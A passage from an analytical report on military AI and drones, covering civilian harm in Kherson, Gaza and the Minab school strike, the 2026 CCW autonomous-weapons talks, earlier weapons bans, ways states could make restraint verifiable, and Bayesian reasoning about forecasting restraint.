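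Public opinion has a weaker link to policy under the governments that Western planners worry about most. In Jungherr and colleagues' data, differences between countries account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI, so people in China and the West hold broadly similar ranges of opinion. But a Chinese leader does not face an election and can do more to control what the public hears about a war, so similar opinions may restrain Chinese and Western governments very differently. People in China or Russia may also be careful about what they tell a pollster, and their answers may repeat what they hear from state media.

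Surveys are more useful for predicting how easily a government could win support for abandoning a limit. In the American polls, support for developing AI weapons rose by about 15 percentage points when people were told that rivals were developing them. Jungherr and colleagues found hints of the same reaction in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, where people who distrusted Russia were slightly more favourable to military AI. If people in rival states react similarly, each government's weapons programme makes the other's easier to justify at home. A leader could also cite rivals' weapons to justify loosening the rules on targeting.

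## AI and drones in wars since 2022

Armies have used drones and targeting software among civilians in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Their conduct in these wars is more direct evidence than any survey or war game. But news reports often call a drone attack an AI attack even when a person flew the drone, so many of the best-known cases involved little AI.

### Which attacks involved AI

A soldier usually flies a short-range drone from a few kilometres away. The soldier watches live video from the drone's camera, picks a target, and steers the drone into it or drops a grenade. None of this requires AI. Some newer drones carry guidance software that locks on to the target the pilot picked and steers the drone for the last stretch, so the attack can succeed even if jamming cuts the radio link. Only a drone that selects its own targets after launch is an autonomous weapon.

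AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), a commentary by a reporter who spent time with Ukrainian drone units, attributes 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine to drones. According to the commentary, human operators still authorised the strikes at the time. It also cites a claim by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert in electronic warfare, that Russia was deploying exploding drones that find and strike targets without an operator. If he is right, people on the ground would have no easy way to tell whether the drone that attacked them had an operator.

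Decision-support software can contribute to civilian deaths even when no drone is used, because a crewed aircraft or a cruise missile can strike the targets it recommends. Researchers can learn about AI from an attack only if they know who or what picked the target and how much the person who approved it checked.

| Case | Who or what picked targets | How civilians came to harm | Could the other side answer in kind? | Did outcry change conduct? |
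|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drones around Kherson | Pilots watching video | Deliberate attack, UN investigators found | Yes | No sign of it |
| Ukrainian drones at the front | Pilots, some with guidance software | Loose rules, by soldiers' accounts | Yes | Unknown |
| Israel in Gaza | Software recommended, officers approved | Loose rules, by officers' accounts; the army disputes this | Barely | Somewhat, by officers' accounts |
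| United States in Minab, Iran | Software recommended, people decided | Reckless failure to check, UN investigators found; the US rejects this | Only in part | Yes, in procedures |

### Kherson

Kherson is a Ukrainian-held city on the right bank of the Dnipro River, within range of small drones flown by Russian troops on the other side. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of attacking civilians there. The Commission found that the main purpose of the attacks was to spread terror.

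The drone attacks began in July 2024 in Kherson city and 16 other localities along more than 100 kilometres of river, according to UN Geneva (2025). By May 2025 they had killed roughly 150 civilians (JURIST, *UN investigators*), or about one every two days. The Kyiv Independent reported that the Commission drew on more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews.

Russia denies targeting civilians, but error is a poor explanation because the drone pilots could see their targets on video. The UN Commission also took the regular pattern of the attacks as a sign that someone had planned and directed them, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces' drone attacks against civilians* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Intention to kill* recounts the Commission's later findings that drones also struck homes and first responders.

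The attacks killed 150 people, far fewer than the massacres in Sudan, but the Commission found that they also served to drive people out, which does not require killing most of them. When a drone may appear over any bus stop, people stay home and eventually leave. Russia claims Kherson province, so the campaign fits Downes's finding that states seeking to annex land are more likely to attack the people living there.

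Ukraine has large numbers of similar drones, but the possibility of retaliation did not prevent the campaign. One reason may be that most of the civilians within reach across the river are Ukrainians living under occupation. Having similar drones did not give Ukraine an equal ability to retaliate, because answering in kind would have killed its own citizens.

Condemnation had no visible effect either. Five months after its first report, the Commission described coordinated attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river in three provinces, and found that they amounted to murder and the forcible transfer of population, according to UN News (2025). The larger area may partly reflect a wider investigation, since the Commission had first looked only at Kherson province.

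The drone attacks around Kherson show that an army willing to terrorise civilians will use a cheap new tool to do it. They also weaken the hope that human participation will prevent atrocities. Amodei worries that autonomous weapons would leave too few people in a position to refuse. Many of the pilots around Kherson were in that position and watched their victims on a screen, yet the attacks went on for months. Requiring a person to approve every strike therefore protects civilians only if that person is unwilling to kill them.

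The number of trained pilots limits the campaign, because each attack occupies one of them. Software that let one pilot direct ten drones would remove much of that limit.

### Ukrainian conduct by the same standard

Ukrainian soldiers fly the same kinds of drones, and some say their own side's limits are weakening. Illia, a member of a National Guard brigade, told AI Frontiers that if Russians violate the norms of warfare, "we must respond accordingly". He praised automated guidance but said he had seen it lock on to a target "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". According to the same commentary, Ukraine has changed its drone training so that pilots treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats.

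Russian tactics have contributed to this. According to the same reporting, Russian troops have attacked in civilian vehicles and used scouts in civilian clothes. A Ukrainian drone pilot predicted in 2023 that drones would push Russian soldiers into civilian vehicles and so endanger the people who normally use them. By law, an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. If Ukraine now trains its pilots to presume the opposite, it is loosening that rule, which Russian tactics had already made dangerous to follow.

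These accounts suggest loose rules, and perhaps some indiscriminate attacks, but not a campaign to terrorise civilians. They are much weaker evidence than the Commission had for Kherson, because they come from a handful of soldiers who spoke to one reporter, and the commentary does not document the change in training. Russia keeps UN investigators out of the territory it occupies, where Ukrainian drones would do most of their harm, so a lack of findings about Ukraine would not show that Ukrainian pilots are careful.

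Illia's remark also leaves the role of AI unclear. The software may have worked as intended, locking on to a car that the pilot had chosen, or it may have malfunctioned and switched from a military vehicle to a civilian one nearby. Without records from the drone, an investigator could not easily tell whether the pilot or the software was at fault.

In the war in Ukraine, reciprocity worked against civilians. Both sides could retaliate in kind, and Illia treats each Russian breach as a reason to drop a limit. Morrow similarly found that one side's violation often came shortly before the other's. Military need also weakens limits. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in 2025 that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force, because it needed efficient weapons.

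Ukraine has one strong reason for restraint, since it depends on arms from democracies that have joined the treaties protecting civilians. Appel and Prorok found that states with such partners killed fewer civilians. But donors would have to learn about a violation before they could respond to it, and that is harder when the only witnesses are under Russian occupation.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

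Israel's army used two decision-support systems in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings to strike, while Lavender marks people as suspected fighters.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the news sites +972 and Local Call. The Guardian reported in April 2024, in an article listed by the AI Incident Database, that the system had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas. The officers said, according to L'Orient Today's summary, that Lavender erred at least 10 per cent of the time. They said the army still accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter the software marked.

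One officer said that the army bombed suspected fighters in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option", and that it is "much easier to bomb a family's home", according to a copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database. Another source spent about 20 seconds on each target and described his role as a "rubber stamp", according to The Conversation.

At 20 seconds per name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Spending an hour on each name would take the same person about 18 years. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly listed, and a 20-second check would catch few of them.

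The army disputes this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require independent examinations but leave analysts too little time to do them. Elliott (2024) tries to reconcile the journalists' allegations with the army's version in *Expedient or Reckless?*.

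Outsiders do not know how many strikes began with a recommendation from Lavender, how many civilians those strikes killed, or how the army measured the error rate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection, but finds that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The six officers' accounts are detailed and agree on the main points, but they are too few to show how the whole army behaved.

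If they are right, people made the decisions that did the most harm. Commanders set how many bystander deaths they would accept and chose to strike junior fighters at home. But a rule that permits killing 15 bystanders for each junior fighter can lead to many more deaths if a program lists tens of thousands of such fighters than if analysts can identify only a few hundred.

Hamas could not retaliate on a similar scale, but it tried to deter the bombing. On 9 October 2023 its armed wing threatened to execute a hostage whenever Israel bombed homes without warning, but the bombing continued. Pressure from Israel's ally, the United States, may have done more. Some of the officers told +972 that it was part of the reason the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home by April 2024. Another reason they gave was that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed and their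 residents had moved.

### The school in Minab

In the best-documented case from 2026, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

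Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the United States was using the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Bloomberg described Maven's role in the strike based on interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted those recommendations too much.

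People had several chances to catch the error. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite picture showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. These details come from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's findings. The headline overstates the role of AI, since the article gives equal weight to outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Three sources also told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

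The Pentagon had also weakened its safeguards. Erfan reports that under Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth it cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that nobody from that team reviewed the site. Hegseth had publicly criticised "stupid rules of engagement", according to Michigan Public (2026).

Researchers and officials disagree about how much AI was to blame. Former military officials told Semafor in March that people were at fault for giving Maven outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Lawfare blames a flawed process for choosing targets. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

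Maven may still have made the error more likely to kill. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the software cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. If each file had a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake this serious, a campaign that struck 50 targets would have about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one such mistake, and one that struck 1,000 would have about a 63 per cent chance. Bloomberg's sources also said that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. It did not do this, so those staff had apparently come to rely on a check that did not exist.

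The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, it concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and called the failure to identify it "beyond mere negligence". Anzalone writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, but this does not necessarily mean that the attackers knew it was a school. They could have aimed at the building while wrongly believing that it was military, and the mission found that they acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* describes the crime as an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes describes it as targeting a civilian object.

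Whether a strike is a mistake or a crime depends partly on how careless the attacker was. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that gross failures to verify a target can serve as evidence of intent or recklessness. Human Rights Watch sees a failure to take all feasible precautions (*Iran*, 2026). The White House rejects the UN findings, and Hegseth had earlier insisted that "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even if he is right about American intentions, those intentions did not prevent the harm to children in Minab.

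Fear of retaliation could hardly have prevented this strike, even though Iran had missiles and used them against neighbouring countries. A threat can deter an act only if someone knowingly chooses it. If the commanders thought they were bombing a naval base, a threat to retaliate for the killing of schoolchildren would have helped only by making them check their targets more carefully.

The outcry did lead to changes in procedure. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the software. It can now re-examine old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. Staff must also do more to update information on planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct errors in the military's main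 databases, and some officials fear that old data could cause another such strike.

The United States has been slower to accept responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that for months commanders did not order a standard intelligence review that would have helped explain the strike. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and Bloomberg's sources said officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

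The American military had used Maven in an operation that harmed civilians before Minab. In early 2024 a Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq, which reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, according to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths. The 2024 operation was far smaller and took place before the cuts to the civilian-harm staff, so comparing the two cases cannot show whether the pace, the cuts or the software mattered most in 2026.

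### Limits set by soldiers, suppliers and allies

Two Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to AI Frontiers wanted restrictions on their own side's weapons. Vasyl, who commands a drone unit, thought AI should only guide munitions to coordinates that a person had entered in advance. Danilo, from another brigade, said a person must take part in every process. Their views show that some soldiers under attack still see reasons for restraint, though neither man sets army policy.

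Suppliers have more power because they can withhold the product. In September 2025, almost two years into the war in Gaza, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, but that limit did not apply to the strike on Minab because people approved the targets there. Maven contained Anthropic's Claude model, according to The Decoder. Amnesty International noted that the company's chief executive later admitted he did not know whether or how the military had used its software to choose targets in Iran. Without that knowledge, a supplier will struggle to enforce limits on how its product is used.

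Allies can also withhold weapons, though they may later reverse the decision. In May 2024 the Biden administration held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because it feared how Israel would use them in the crowded city of Rafah. The Trump administration released them in January 2025. The hold, like American pressure over targets in Gaza, restrained a government that depended on American arms. Russia makes most of its own drones, though often with imported parts, and its partners have shown little wish to punish it for its attacks in Kherson.

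### Fully autonomous attacks on civilians

No government in these wars is known to have released large numbers of autonomous weapons to hunt civilians. This is poor evidence of restraint, because the armies may have been unable to do it. Guidance software that cannot reliably tell one vehicle from another is already good enough to terrorize civilians, but a large attack would also require thousands of drones, enough explosives and launch crews, and a way to coordinate the drones under jamming. An army could lack any of these. Armed groups would find such an attack harder still, and their drone attacks in Sudan and elsewhere also seem to have relied on human operators.

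Russia's conduct in Kherson is some evidence of how much violence it will use. Its artillery and aerial bombs could have killed more people in the city in a day than its drones killed in their first ten months, yet it has not levelled Kherson as it did much of Mariupol in 2022. Its commanders may have wanted to empty the city using few resources, or saved their bombs for the front, or worried about the reaction abroad. Only worry about the reaction abroad would be a reason to expect them to hold back once they had working autonomous drones, because such drones would let them empty a city with fewer resources and leave more bombs for the front.

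## Treaties, pledges and negotiations as evidence of intent

For years, governments have told one another how they intend to use autonomous weapons by voting on resolutions, publishing policies and negotiating drafts in Geneva. A forecaster can learn from this only if governments that intend to keep a limit vote, publish and negotiate differently from those that don't.

Suppose half of all governments would refrain from using military AI against civilians in a war and half would not. If 90 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second vote for a resolution that requires nothing of them, the chance that a government voting in favour would show restraint is 53 per cent, up from 50. For a government voting against, it is 33 per cent. Now suppose a promise is more demanding, perhaps because it lets inspectors into military bases, so 60 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of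 the second make it. The chance that a government making that promise would show restraint is 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a promise that requires little is weak evidence even when it is sincere.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed in 1980, restricts weapons that its members consider indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible parts of an agreement and, according to a United Nations transcript, adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

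By then, 76 states had called the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its members. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked in October for a strict mandate with 25 days of negotiation in 2027. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the conference to work towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

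*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the conference. It was published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed words.

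On Friday night the majority made several concessions. The "protocol", which would have been binding, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and neither was in the draft by half past three.

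The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The previous mandate, quoted by the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025), had asked experts only for "elements of an instrument", so governments have moved from drafting parts of a text to drafting a whole one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

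### Who opposed binding rules

The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. Bot Mutiny reports that Russia and Israel joined it in resisting a timetable for a binding agreement, and that Britain did not support the October appeal. Løvold blames both Washington and Moscow for weakening the text, but describes Russia as the final holdout.

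In 2023 Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, saying the text undermined work under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Three years later it stopped the CCW from starting negotiations, so its main objection was probably not to the venue.

China's position has been less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having features such as an inability to be stopped once started and an ability to learn beyond what people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by renouncing it.

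Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama campaigned for a treaty to be negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). None of them is fighting another state, and their support is weak evidence about the governments that most worry military planners. Pakistan is a more interesting case because it called for a ban as early as 2013 despite facing a larger rival, India, with which it exchanged drone strikes in 2025.

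No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and large majorities there have supported action on autonomous weapons. The votes below took place in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | – | – |

These figures come from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, all published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN record *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Such resolutions are not binding, which makes them easy to support.

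A government's position can also change quickly. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI. A year later, under a new president, it voted against a similar one, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. It objected that the resolution could lead to global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

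### What opposition does and does not reveal

A state may oppose a resolution without wanting to do what it forbids. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution demanding that people keep control over nuclear weapons as armed forces introduce AI into command systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had publicly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have disliked other parts of the text, or the idea of the Assembly setting rules for their arsenals.

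Russia's resistance in Geneva is similarly ambiguous. It shows that Moscow wants to keep its options open, but not which ones it would use. It is also weak evidence against the view that such governments consider treaties worthless, since a government that planned to sign a treaty and ignore it would have little reason to argue until dawn over the word "negotiate". Russia may expect binding rules to harm it, for example through the loss of foreign suppliers of drone parts. But the delegation may simply have lacked the authority to agree. Løvold reports that its head said Moscow had not authorised any agreement to negotiate.

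Even a strong treaty might miss much of the danger. *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. But people approved the targets in Gaza and Minab, and pilots chose them around Kherson. A treaty limited to weapons of this kind would not have applied to any of those attacks, so a government could sign and obey it and still kill many civilians with the help of AI.

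### What national policies promise civilians

A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires the American armed forces to design autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban these weapons. Senior officials must review some of them before development and again before use, but the Pentagon can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2022 Britain rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Both governments can still decide for themselves what is appropriate.

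International declarations are similarly loose. In 2019 the CCW's members, including Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states later endorsed. It calls for testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also encourages governments to use AI to protect civilians better, but it provides for no inspections or penalties.

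A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a joint call to action. At the 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not.

Most of these documents repeat duties that armies already have towards civilians. None sets a minimum time for checking a target or a maximum number of bystanders an attack may kill. An army that spent 20 seconds checking each name on a target list could still argue that a person had exercised judgement.

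Governments can also abandon their own policies without announcing it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a detailed plan for reducing civilian harm. By the time of the strike on Minab, it had reportedly cut most of the Central Command team that did this work. The team's staffing would have been a better guide to American conduct than the text of the plan.

### How well earlier bans predicted conduct

The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent, because it shows that governments can agree to forgo a weapon before it becomes common and that the agreement can last. In October 1995 the CCW's members banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies had scarcely used them, but a Chinese company had offered one for sale and the United States had been developing others. There is no sign that any army has used such weapons widely in the three decades since.

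But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. A soldier close enough to aim a laser at someone's eyes can often shoot instead, and the ban still allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. Governments might have neglected blinding lasers even without a treaty. Autonomous drones are different because they can keep attacking when jamming cuts their radio links, an ability that armies in Ukraine badly want.

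A state can also sign a treaty it does not intend to keep. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the work had continued. Even so, there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union used these weapons in a war after signing. Anyone who trusted its signature would have been badly wrong about the weapons programme, but might have been right to expect that the weapons would not be used.

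States may abandon even sincere pledges when they feel threatened, as happened with the 1997 landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all belonged to it for more than a decade when they gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined and had laid mines across Ukraine. The five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine could not lawfully leave during a war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

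These are democracies, and nothing suggests they joined in bad faith. They kept their promises while they felt safe. A forecast that a state will keep to a limit on AI weapons should therefore specify how threatened the state will feel and whether its enemy has accepted the same limit. If Russia stays outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would face the same choice again.

The withdrawals are weaker evidence about intentions towards civilians. All five governments said they would keep obeying humanitarian law. Mines laid along their own borders would mostly endanger their own people, so they have more reason to be careful than an army sending drones into enemy towns. They also gave the six months' notice the treaty required, so a rival could see the change coming, whereas an army can relax the settings of its targeting software in secret.

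### Why some limits last

In a 2022 study for CNAS, Scharre and Lamberth examine attempts to control weapons since ancient times. They argue that governments are more willing to accept a limit when a weapon seems horrible and its military value seems low. The limit also has to be clear, and each side needs some way to check that the other is complying. The table rates older bans and possible limits on AI on these four factors. The ratings are rough judgements.

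| What the limit forbids | Military value | Horror | Is the limit clear? | Can rivals check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | High | Fairly | Partly, from injuries and captured weapons |
| Anti-personnel landmines | High for a state that fears invasion | High | Yes | Largely, from mines in the ground |
| Autonomous weapons that attack people | High, especially under jamming | Fairly high | Disputed | Poorly, since a piloted drone can look the same |
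| Rushed approval of targets that software suggests | High, because it saves time | Low | No | Hardly at all |
| Deliberate attacks on civilians | Depends on war aims | Very high | Yes | Often, from victims and damage |

Like blinding lasers, autonomous weapons that attack people are horrifying, but they have much greater military value. In that, they are closer to landmines, and rivals would find compliance with a ban harder to check. Delay also makes a ban harder to achieve. Activists cited in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News say drones that can strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. By 2028 more armies may have trained with such weapons and come to depend on them.

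Rushed approval of targets is the hardest practice to restrict by treaty, although it may endanger more people. Campaigners have no frightening new weapon to show the public, and an officer can meet a requirement for human approval by barely glancing at a file. Governments could set a clearer rule, such as requiring two analysts to check every target independently, but foreign inspectors would struggle to confirm that the checks took place.

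The last row shows a weakness in using these factors to forecast conduct. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians is clear, and most people find such attacks horrifying, yet armies have repeatedly broken it. The factors explain fairly well why governments give up particular weapons. They are less useful when a government wants to harm civilians, because it can do so by other means.

### Whether conduct or diplomacy sets the standard

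In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that researchers focus too much on treaty talks when they look for norms. They say norms also emerge from practice, as armed forces develop, test and use weapons. Routine military practices can come to seem appropriate even if no government publicly defends them as a new standard.

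The 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* traces this process in air defence. Armies automated air defence systems over decades because missiles and aircraft arrive too quickly for people to work through every step. The operator's role shrank to supervising a machine, often with only seconds to object. Most governments came to accept these systems, so people got used to very limited human control well before diplomats began to debate how much the law should require.

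The same could happen with targeting software. If other armies copy the methods that Israeli officers say were used in Gaza, a 20-second check may become what governments mean by human approval. Each state could point out that its rivals work the same way, without rejecting the law on proportionality or precaution, and a later treaty might confirm the practice.

Supporters of the Geneva talks think diplomacy can influence conduct before any law exists. Officials who have defended a principle for years may find it awkward to abandon, and military lawyers can cite agreed language when they object to a plan. The failed gas ban of 1899 and the early campaigns against nuclear weapons seem to have helped establish later limits.

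The two views conflict less than they seem to, since practice can also tighten standards. The American military tightened its checks on targets after the strike on Minab, although no treaty required it to. But many who condemned the strike appealed to duties governments had already accepted, such as checking targets. Agreed language probably helps most when outsiders learn what happened and the army cares about their reaction. In Kherson, investigators documented the attacks in detail, but Russia continued them.

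If Bode and Huelss are right, a forecaster should give more weight to training manuals, staffing and recent strikes than to speeches in Geneva. But governments usually keep their manuals secret, and some of the evidence appears only after people have died.

### How a state could make its restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how a state could convince others that it will hold back, and why software makes this hard to verify. A government cannot prove its good intentions by announcing them, since one with bad intentions can make the same announcement. It has to do something that would be damaging or awkward for a government planning to break its word.

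A government could reassure a rival by keeping armed drones out of range of its cities and letting it watch the bases by satellite. The rival would then have some warning if the drones were moved forward. Similar assurance about the drones' software is much harder to give. An inspector who examined a drone's program could not be sure that it was still running the next day, and the army might have hidden a second version. The inspection could also reveal weaknesses that an enemy might exploit.

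Records of past decisions may be easier to examine than software. Suppose an army logs who approved each target, how long the check took and how many civilian deaths the planners expected. Each day it publishes a digital fingerprint of the log, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single entry. The army can keep the log itself secret during the war. If investigators later obtain the log, they can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that nobody has edited the entries since the army published it.

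Officers could still enter false estimates from the start, leave out embarrassing strikes or refuse to hand over the log. Investigators would also need to compare it with satellite pictures, wreckage and witness accounts. But lying in a log is riskier than lying in a speech, because one mismatch with the evidence on the ground could discredit the rest of the log.

A government could also make its limits harder to reverse. A parliament could write them into law, fund an independent office to review strikes, and require public notice before any change. These measures would be more credible in a country whose courts and newspapers can challenge the army. In a dictatorship, the leader who made the law could set it aside, so foreign observers would need their own access.

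Governments can offer some of this evidence without waiting for a treaty. Russia could admit UN investigators to the parts of Ukraine it occupies, and the Pentagon could publish its inquiry into the Minab strike.

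## Forecasts of restraint and why they are hard to test

Nobody can check a forecast that a government will refrain from using AI to attack civilians the way they can check a weather forecast. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain knows the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts anyone can check whether it rained about 70 per cent of the time. If a government published its strike logs, forecasters would have more evidence, but they would still rarely find out whether their forecasts of its restraint were accurate.

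### Four explanations for a quiet year

Suppose a hostile government goes a year without sending autonomous drones to attack people in a neighbour's city. It may fear retaliation, or its leaders may find such an attack morally unacceptable. But it may also lack drones that work, or have nothing to gain from an attack. Only the first two explanations count as restraint, and all four look the same from outside.

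Bayes' rule gives the odds between any two explanations after a piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | first explanation) / P(evidence | second explanation)

A forecaster might explain an adversary's restraint by assigning 30 per cent probability to deterrence, 20 per cent to a norm, 40 per cent to inability and 10 per cent to lack of interest. If each explanation makes a year without military AI being used against civilians 98 per cent likely, neither one such year nor ten would change those probabilities.

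A quiet year does count against a fifth possibility, that the government is able and eager to attack and nothing holds it back. If the forecaster had given this possibility a probability of 20 per cent, and a quiet year was only 50 per cent likely under it, its probability would fall to about 11 per cent. The forecaster can reasonably worry less, but has learned nothing about why no attack came.

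The reason for a government's restraint matters because it affects when that restraint might end. A government that fears retaliation becomes dangerous if its victim can no longer retaliate, or, if it merely lacks working drones, when it buys better ones. To identify the reason, a forecaster needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose the government demonstrates a working swarm and then a second year passes without an attack. If inability had been the only barrier, the chance of that second year might be only 50 per cent. The forecaster's probability that inability explains the restraint would drop from 40 per cent to about 25, but deterrence would still be one and a half times as likely as a norm. Distinguishing between those two usually requires records of what leaders said in private, which historians may not see for decades.

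### What 81 quiet years can show

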